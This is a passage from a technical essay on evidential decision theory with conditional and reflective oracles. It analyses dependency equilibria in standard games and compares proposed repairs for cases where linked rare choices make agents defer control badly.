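The first agent expects 0.5 whether it takes action 1 or defers, and the second expects 0.5 from either plan. Every question is therefore a tie, and a reflective COD can produce this behaviour, even though action 2 actually yields 0.6 and action 3 only 0.4. So the second theorem fails for players with three actions. The first theorem still holds if we choose a COD in which unused plans carry no information about the other players.

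### The Prisoner's Dilemma

For two players with two actions each, a fully mixed conditional equilibrium is the same as a fully mixed dependency equilibrium, the concept from the previous section for players whose choices are probabilistically dependent. Spohn (2007) works out several examples in *Dependency Equilibria*, including a Prisoner's Dilemma. In it, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

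One family of equilibria is symmetric between the players. If each cooperates with probability x, both cooperate with probability x(1 + x)/2, both defect with probability (1 − x)(2 − x)/2, and each of the other two outcomes has probability x(1 − x)/2. Cooperating and defecting then both have an expected payoff of 1 + x.

| x | Both cooperate | Only the first cooperates | Only the second cooperates | Both defect | Payoff to each |
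|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.855 | 1.1 |

In the top row, a player that cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.95, while a player that defects puts that probability at 0.45. This difference cancels the extra payoff from defecting. In the limit as x approaches 1, the players always cooperate, and in the limit as x approaches 0, they always defect. A limit of reflective CODs is also reflective, so COEDT allows both outcomes.

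Linked choices therefore do some good here, since mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Cooperation requires a strong link, however. Defecting from mutual cooperation looks better than cooperating unless a player expects the other to defect with it at least half the time.

Spohn also finds a family of dependency equilibria that favours one player. At its extreme, three outcomes are equally likely: both cooperate, only the second cooperates, or both defect. The first player then gets 2 on average and the second gets 1. The second can't do worse, because defecting guarantees at least 1 however the players' actions are linked. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove in *Dependency Equilibria* that no dependency equilibrium gives a player less than it could guarantee itself with a single action.

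This rules out an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates while the other always defects. *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) lists that outcome as an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma because it uses a broader definition, in which the approximating numbers needn't be probabilities and may even be negative or complex. CODs have to use actual probabilities, so the extra equilibria don't apply to them.

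### Stag Hunt, Chicken and Hi-Lo

In one version of the Stag Hunt, a hare is always worth 1, and a stag is worth 2 to each player if both hunt it and 0 to a player who hunts it alone. Hunting the stag gives a player the same average payoff as hunting hares only if the other player joins in half the time. The three outcomes in which somebody hunts the stag must therefore be equally likely. Their common probability can be anything between 0 and 1/3, and both players always get 1 on average. One of these equilibria is the Nash equilibrium in which each player independently hunts the stag with probability 1/2. The rest are new, but none gives either player less than always hunting hares.

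The equilibrium in which both players always hunt the stag has a payoff of 2 and is separate from this line. When both players nearly always hunt the stag, hunting the stag yields almost 2 and hunting hares yields 1, so no fully mixed conditional equilibrium is nearby.

Chicken gives similar results. Suppose a driver who swerves always gets 4, and one who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and 0 in a crash. Each driver gets 4 along a line of equilibria, and in two more equilibria one driver always swerves and the other never does. If both went straight independently one time in ten, each would get 4.05 on average. But going straight would then average 4.5, compared with 4 for swerving, so the oracle would have to recommend going straight every time.

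In these versions of Stag Hunt and Chicken, a safe action keeps every equilibrium payoff from falling below a decent level. Hi-Lo, the common-payoff game in which matching on High pays 2, matching on Low pays 1 and a mismatch pays nothing, has no such action. Consider the following distribution:

| | Second chooses High | Second chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses High** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **First chooses Low** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

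Choosing High gives an expected payoff of 2 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.5, and choosing Low gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. This is a fully mixed conditional equilibrium, but its payoff is lower than that of every Nash equilibrium of the game, the worst of which gives 2/3. Spohn and colleagues derive the whole family of these conditional equilibria. At one end, the players always choose differently, with both mismatches equally likely, and get 0. Each player then expects the other to do the opposite of whatever it chooses.

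Spohn and colleagues also accept equilibria with any other split of probability between the two mismatches, including the one in which the first player always chooses High and the second always chooses Low. COEDT keeps only the even split (again by a new calculation). To see why a fixed mismatch fails, consider an approximation to it in which both players choose High with tiny probability α and both choose Low with tiny probability β.

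- The first player expects about 2α from its usual High. From its rare Low it expects β divided by a small number. It keeps choosing High only if 2α is larger than β.
- The second player expects about β from its usual Low and 2α divided by a small number from its rare High. It keeps choosing Low only if β is larger than 2α.

The two conditions can't both hold, so a correct oracle would redirect at least one player. The definition Spohn and colleagues use compares payoffs only in the limit, where every payoff here can be made to equal 0. They mention that one might want to exclude such cases.

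Even so, the surviving split is enough to answer the question for agents with identical payoffs. In Hi-Lo, two separate agents can get the game's worst payoff, which can't happen in the two-step game.

### What the two theorems leave out

An equilibrium is on the boundary if at least one outcome has probability zero. This includes every equilibrium in which an agent always defers or never defers. Games 1 and 2 have no fully mixed conditional equilibria, because in any fully mixed distribution, acting well does better than acting badly in Game 1, and deferring does better than keeping control in Game 2. The two theorems therefore don't cover Taylor's counterexample or the failure in Game 1.

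Boundary equilibria are harder to describe because they depend on what an agent expects from actions it never takes. Some, like constant cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, are limits of fully mixed equilibria, so we can find them by following a family of those equilibria to its limit. Others, like constant stag hunting, can't be found this way because the players strictly prefer hunting stag.

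Portakal and Windisch show how easily a definition can miss the second kind. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Each gets 2 if both attend the concert that person prefers, 1 if both attend the other, and 0 if they go separately. When both always go to Bach, the Bach lover gets 2 and could never get more than 1 by going to Stravinsky. No approximation can make the two options' payoffs equal, so requiring equality in the limit excludes this Nash equilibrium. A reflective COD only has to favour the better action, so it can include this equilibrium.

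### A folk theorem for COEDT?

The folk theorems for repeated games describe which outcomes patient players can sustain, even when their aims are identical. Suppose two engineers do a job together every day. Each gets 1/2 if both are careless, 3/4 if only one is thorough, 1 if both are thorough, and nothing if either refuses to work. Each follows the rule "be careless, but if anyone ever does otherwise, refuse to work from then on".

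An engineer who is thorough today gains 1/4 but gets nothing on every later day, because both engineers then refuse to work. Both therefore stay careless. The refusals would hurt both of them, but they never happen. If they did begin, neither engineer could do better by returning to work alone.

The bad outcome in Game 2 has a similar structure, except that the link between the agents' rare choices replaces repetition and observation. A natural conjecture is that a general folk theorem holds for COEDT, in which such links could sustain any outcome that repeated play could.

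Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a result of this type for dependency equilibria. Given an outcome and a mixed punishment strategy for each player, the outcome is a dependency equilibrium if no player could do better than it with any action against the others' punishment strategies. The proof assigns almost all the probability to the outcome and the rest to the punishment strategies, so when a player departs from the outcome, the others are playing their punishment strategies.

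The same approximations work for COEDT when the chosen outcome is strictly better for everyone, because a correct oracle then recommends the chosen actions from some point in the sequence onwards. Treutlein also extends Spohn's two-player result that any pure outcome at least as good for everyone as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. So the links that sustain bad outcomes also allow good ones, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

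Repeated games complicate the general conjecture because players can see who deviated first and punish that player. A COEDT agent considering a rare action must average over all the cases in which it takes that action. In some cases the other players are punishing it, but in others it is punishing someone else and may be doing well. It may therefore be impossible to punish every player as harshly as possible at the same time.

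Two players can avoid this problem, since each one's punishment strategy only has to work against the other. Spohn and colleagues offer a two-player game as evidence that an outcome can fail to be an equilibrium even though it pays both players more than they could guarantee themselves. In their game, the outcome in question pays 2 each:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | −1, −1 |
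| **Row 2** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **Row 3** | −1, −1 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |

But their argument gives no weight in the approximations to the outcomes that pay −1, and their definition doesn't require this. Suppose the rare outcomes are mostly row 2 with column 2, row 3 with column 2, row 3 with column 1, and row 1 with column 3, in the proportions 2 : 4 : 5 : 1. Then row 2 pays the row player 0 and row 3 pays about 1.67, while column 2 pays the column player about 1.67 and column 3 pays −1. Neither player has reason to depart, so the outcome is an equilibrium after all.

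With three players, the complication can defeat the conjecture, as a new example shows. Ann, Bob and Carol can each stay or move. If all stay, each gets 1/4. Anyone who stays while somebody else moves gets 0. A lone mover gets 1, and so does everyone if all three move. When exactly two move, one of them is punished:

| Who moves | Gets 0 | Gets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Ann | Bob |
| Bob and Carol | Bob | Carol |
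| Carol and Ann | Carol | Ann |

In repeated play, Bob can hold Ann to 0 by moving while Carol stays, Carol can do the same to Bob, and Ann can do the same to Carol. Patient players can therefore sustain the outcome in which everyone stays, but not under COEDT. When two players move, they get 1/2 on average, and when one or three move, each mover gets 1. However we link the rare moves, at least one player expects 1/2 or more from moving, compared with about 1/4 from staying, so with a correct oracle, that player moves.

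This protection disappears when all the players share the same payoff, because punishing another player hurts the punisher just as much. Every rare action can then look bad at the same time, as in the chain of ten bills.

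## What repairs have been proposed, and what does each give up?

Both of COEDT's failures come from correlations between rare choices. In Game 2, the second agent settles for 1/2 because the first agent has usually kept control when the second acts well. In Game 1, the first agent keeps control because its rare deferrals mostly coincide with bad choices. A repair has to break these correlations or make them harmless. But evidential agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because of similar correlations, so that game is a useful third test of whether a repair could also end cooperation. As in the previous section, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

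Only one of the ideas below, a pair of conditions on dominated actions, was a direct response to COEDT's problem with sequences of choices. The others come from work with different aims, and applying them to Games 1 and 2 is new.

### One question for all the actions

Taylor's chain is needed because a conditional oracle can give only two answers. The reflective oracle distributions that came before CODs don't have this limit. A question to one of those oracles can list any number of quantities, and the oracle returns one with the highest expected value.

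Evidential agents could use the same kind of question. A single agent facing the three bills would ask the oracle which bill has the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. In every fully mixed approximation, these expected payoffs are exactly 0, 1/2 and 1 for the 5, the 10 and the 15, so a correct oracle names the 15. No agent has to defer, and the order of the bills doesn't matter. Taylor's existence proof still works because at least one action is always best, and any mixture of correct answers is also correct.

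This change also fixes a problem from the previous section, where a player with three actions faced only ties even though one action yielded 0.6 and another 0.4. If the player asks about all three actions at once, the oracle has to name the one that yields 0.6.

But the repair works only when one agent chooses among all the actions at one time. Each of the two engineers already has just two actions, so their questions stay the same and both failures remain. The repair also fails for someone who leaves part of a decision for tomorrow, unless today's choice is binding.

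### Making joint errors rare

Another repair is to allow only approximations in which the oracle's answers to different questions are independent. This removes both bad outcomes, as the earlier calculations showed. Suitable limits always exist, because for any fixed minimum error rate, Kakutani's theorem gives a set of answers that are correct apart from the forced errors, and we can then let the rate fall to zero.

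Myerson's acceptable correlated equilibrium (1986) requires less but also removes both bad outcomes, because its rule makes joint errors infinitely rarer than single ones. For example, if the second agent in Game 2 departs alone with probability ε and both agents depart with probability ε², acting well is worth 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

According to Huang and colleagues, Dhillon and Mertens objected in 1996 that players in Myerson's concept don't learn of their own errors, so their beliefs about other players' errors can conflict with their own information. Dhillon and Mertens required independent errors instead. It is also hard to see why joint errors should be the rarer kind, since a single draw from a COD fixes the answers to every question.

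The main cost of either restriction is cooperation between twins. Suppose two players run the same program, but each receives a number, like the agents in Taylor's chain, so they ask the oracle different questions. Both normally cooperate, and the table shows three patterns of rare defection. (The numbers are new, and the two twins err equally often.)

| Pattern of errors | This twin defects alone | Both defect | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
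|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly joint | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| Mostly single, as under Myerson's rule | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.98 | 2.82 |
| Independent | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1.98 | 2.98 |

Only when errors are mostly joint does an evidential twin prefer to cooperate.

The bad outcomes of Games 1 and 2 require links of the same strength, so with these payoffs, any cap on how often agents err together that removes the bad outcomes also prevents the twins from cooperating.

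Exact copies can still cooperate. If both twins receive the same input, they put the same question to the same oracle and get the same answer, so neither can defect alone. They are choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1, and they cooperate for the same reason that the agent in the 5-and-10 problem takes the 10. Independence therefore gives up cooperation only between agents that reason alike but ask different questions.

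### Evaluating actions causally

A causal agent ignores the links because it holds the others' choices fixed when it compares its actions. Reflective oracle distributions suit such agents. An answer is correct if it is best conditional on the oracle having given it. Causal agents who follow these answers play exactly the correlated equilibria of their game.

In Game 2, the only correlated equilibrium is the good outcome. In Game 1, correlated equilibrium still allows the original collapse, so causal agents also need trembles to rule it out, and these work even if they are linked. The drawback of this repair is that the twins now defect.

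Causal evaluation also requires a deterministic agent to imagine a world in which a law of physics fails, a drawback Taylor noted. If the agent and its counterpart are exact copies, the imagined world breaks a law of logic as well, because the same program with the same input would have to return "defect" in one place and "cooperate" in another.

Abram Demski raises a related objection in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), which compares causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT). On this view, experience shouldn't be able to systematically correct an agent's estimates of what its actions would bring about.

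In the post's example, an agent picks heads or tails against an opponent who sees the choice before moving, so the agent always gets 0. Each time, a causal agent concludes that the other side would have gotten it 1, so it comes to value each side at 1/2 even though it never wins. If it could get a sure 1/4 by refusing to play, it would still play, whereas an evidential agent would expect 0 from either side and take the 1/4.

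By this argument, causal estimates move towards evidential ones for actions that an agent keeps taking. But as abramdemski acknowledges, the argument doesn't apply to actions that the agent never takes, and the failure in Game 1 depends on such an action.

One could extend the argument by treating causal agents as limits of agents who take each action some of the time, but abramdemski says that this requirement would need a justification. The wider case for equating the two kinds of evaluation also assumes that when an agent randomises, only its own decision influences the result. The post calls this the hardest assumption to accept. Linked trembles violate it because one draw of the oracle influences both agents.

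### Ruling out absurd behaviour in rare cases

The proposal that responds directly to COEDT aims to rule out its irrational threats. It calls an action strictly dominated if every possible result of taking it is worse than every possible result of not taking it. (The usual definition is easier to satisfy because it compares two actions case by case.) It then asks for beliefs that meet two conditions:

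- No agent takes a strictly dominated action with positive probability.
- This is still true conditional on any group of agents taking actions that aren't strictly dominated.

In Game 2, the first agent gets 0 from keeping control and at least 1/2 from deferring, so keeping control is strictly dominated. Acting well is not strictly dominated for the second agent, so the second condition requires the first agent to defer even in the rare cases where the second agent acts well. Acting well is then worth 1, and the threat disappears.

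In Game 1, no action is strictly dominated. Deferring can give a payoff of 0 or 1, while keeping control gives 1/2. If the first agent keeps control, both of the second agent's actions give 1/2. So the conditions don't rule out the outcome where the first agent never defers.

One possible repair is to check again for dominated actions after conditioning on what some agents do. Given a deferral, acting badly brings 0 and acting well brings 1, so this check rules out acting badly even when deferrals are rare. Deferring is then worth 1, which repairs Game 1. But the check also prevents cooperation between twins, because defecting brings 1 more than cooperating whatever the other twin does.

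Whether suitable beliefs exist depends partly on how we define conditional probability. Popper's axioms treat it as basic rather than defining it by division, so a conditional probability can exist even when the condition has probability zero. Demski connects these axioms and COEDT's limits to hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number). An action the agent never takes can then have an infinitesimal probability instead of zero.

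This ensures that the conditional probability exists, but not that its value is sensible. If ε is infinitesimal in the bad sequence for Game 2, acting well is still worth 0.2ε/ε = 0.2. Demski likewise says that hyperreals alone don't solve the problem, because it is far from obvious how to construct the right probabilities.

Nobody seems to have constructed beliefs that meet both conditions in games generally while preserving useful links between agents. The proposal only suggested that hyperreals might help. Independent trembles satisfy both conditions, because one agent's choice then gives no information about another's, but they have the drawback described above.

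A simple construction, also new, works for common-payoff games. We rank the outcomes by payoff and make each level infinitely less likely than the one above it. Given any action, nearly all the probability then falls on the best outcome that action allows. Deferring in Game 1 and acting well in Game 2 are both worth about 1, and the two conditions hold.

However, this construction assumes that the agents' rare choices fit together as well as possible, even when they can't see each other's choices. It also assigns nearly all the probability to the best outcome before any agent has compared its options. If the agents' payoffs conflict, they have no common ranking to use.

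### Choosing a whole plan

A single decision-maker that can settle everything in advance doesn't have to predict its own later choices. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies ex ante optimal policies, which are those the agent would have wanted to commit to before facing the decision.

Games 1 and 2 each have three distinct plans: keep control, defer and act badly, or defer and act well. An oracle that compares the plans directly finds payoffs of 1/2, 0 and 1 in Game 1 and 0, 1/2 and 1 in Game 2. Links between rare choices can't change these values because each plan specifies both choices.

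Planning also preserves cooperation between twins. If both adopt a policy of cooperating with probability x but randomise independently, each expects

2x² + 3x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + x,

so the best policy is always to cooperate. Here the link is between the twins' policies rather than their errors, so it survives even if errors are independent.

One drawback is the number of plans, since thirty yes-or-no decisions already allow more than a billion. Another is that the agent may later want to abandon its plan. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor that is right 75% of the time puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box. The agent can also take a second box containing $1,000. A plan to take only the closed box is worth $750,000 on average, compared with $251,000 for a plan to take both. But once the predictor has acted, taking both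 always brings an extra $1,000, so a causal agent has to be able to bind itself to taking only the closed box. Games 1 and 2 don't have this problem, because the second agent still prefers to act well after a deferral.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. They find two natural forms of evidential evaluation but only one of causal evaluation. In the evidential forms, the agent updates its beliefs on either its next action or its whole policy. The agent values each step assuming it will follow its policy afterwards.

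If the two engineers in Game 1 were one person on successive days, deferring would therefore be worth 1, because that person plans to act well the next day. The link between rare deferrals and rare bad choices would no longer matter. But an agent that reasons this way ignores the risk of its own later mistakes, as players do in quasi-perfect equilibrium, even when it has good reason to fear them.

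Separate agents can use part of this idea. The second agent can wait until it has control and then condition on the first having deferred. In every approximation, acting well is then worth 1, while acting badly is worth 0 in Game 1 and 1/2 in Game 2, so the second agent acts well in both games. This repairs Game 2 but not Game 1, where the first agent, when deciding whether to defer, still takes account of the second's rare mistakes, which may happen mostly when the first agent defers.

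Cooper and colleagues ask whether causal agents could reach the ex ante optimal policy if they were unsure who they are. An agent facing the predictor, for example, might be a simulation that the predictor is running. To apply this to the twins, suppose a causal twin cares about one twin's payoff but thinks it is equally likely to be either twin. Cooperating lowers that payoff by 1 if the agent is the twin it cares about, and raises the payoff by 2 if the agent is the other twin. Cooperating therefore raises the payoff by 1/2 on average, so the causal twin cooperates.

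Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal agent with suitable beliefs may follow the ex ante optimal policy, provided that other agents' policies vary smoothly with its own. Those beliefs may also allow other policies, so the result doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the best one. The proof also assumes that actions at different times are independent once the policies are fixed, so it doesn't cover linked trembles.

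### Choosing the best equilibrium

Two separate agents can share an oracle even if they have no common planner, and a cooperative oracle selects a good equilibrium for them. It is a reflective oracle whose results are Pareto optimal, meaning no other allowed result would make one player better off without making another worse off.

In Game 1, a cooperative oracle leads causal agents to the equilibrium with a payoff of 1, and the only equilibrium in Game 2 also has a payoff of 1. The same rule would work for COEDT, because limits of reflective CODs are also reflective. Every common-payoff game therefore has a reflective COD with the highest available payoff, which is 1 in both games. The rule could also select mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which COEDT allows.

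Pareto optimality requires defining who is in the game. Suppose a jailer gains whenever two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma lose. Every outcome is then Pareto optimal, because the prisoners can't gain without hurting the jailer. Cooperative oracles avoid this by excluding spectators. A change counts as an improvement for a player if it doesn't hurt anyone whose choices affect that player and doesn't affect anyone whose strategy and payoff are independent of that player. The jailer can't influence the prisoners, so a change that helps them can count even though it hurts the jailer.

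A cooperative oracle can select only among the equilibria that the players' own strategies allow, so causal players still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players instead follow the rule "cooperate with the same probability as the other player", every shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium, and a cooperative oracle selects the one where both always cooperate. But if one player's rule is to cooperate with a probability even slightly lower than the other's, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

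The main weakness of this repair for the deferral problem is that selecting an oracle replaces the reasoning it was meant to support. A second agent that expects never to get control still has no reason of its own to plan to act well. It plans to act well because someone chose an oracle that gives it the right answer. Harsanyi and Selten's principle of payoff dominance had the same weakness.

### What do the 2025 results guarantee?

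Wyeth and colleagues study games of any length in which all players consult the same reflective oracle. They prove that mutually optimal strategies exist and that programs with access to the oracle can compute them. Each player acts optimally even after histories that have probability zero, so these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In Game 1, the second agent therefore acts well if it gets control, and the first defers.

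The proof works because the game and the other players' strategies determine what would follow every history, even those that never occur. The second agent can therefore compare 1 with 0, whereas a conditional oracle might have to compare two products that are both zero. But the guarantee, like subgame perfection in general, doesn't prevent the collapse when the junior engineer leaves sealed instructions.

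This theorem assumes that players know each other's strategies. Wyeth and colleagues also prove results about learning, but these describe only actual play. In a repeated game, Bayesian players whose beliefs give enough weight to the others' true strategies eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, even if their beliefs about choices that never arise are wrong.

For players who don't know the game either, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which adds exploration. An agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If Game 1 were repeated, a first agent that gave its colleague a 10% chance of being reliable would initially defer in about one period in ten, and a good result would raise its estimate of the colleague's reliability. In the long run, each player's strategy is almost certain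 to be close to a best reply. But this guarantee doesn't cover choices after histories that never occur, because the probability is taken over the histories that actual play produces.

Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same reflective oracle. They speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind. The agents in Taylor's chain are subagents of this kind.

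These results concern best replies to fixed strategies, so they don't treat a player's own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead models agents that do reason this way. They predict their own actions along with everything else, and exact copies cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

If agents' initial beliefs give some weight to the true description of their world, the agents converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including those about how other agents' behaviour is linked to its own. The definition doesn't itself require an agent that never defers to have accurate beliefs about what would happen if it did, so it allows the same mistaken distrust as self-confirming equilibrium.
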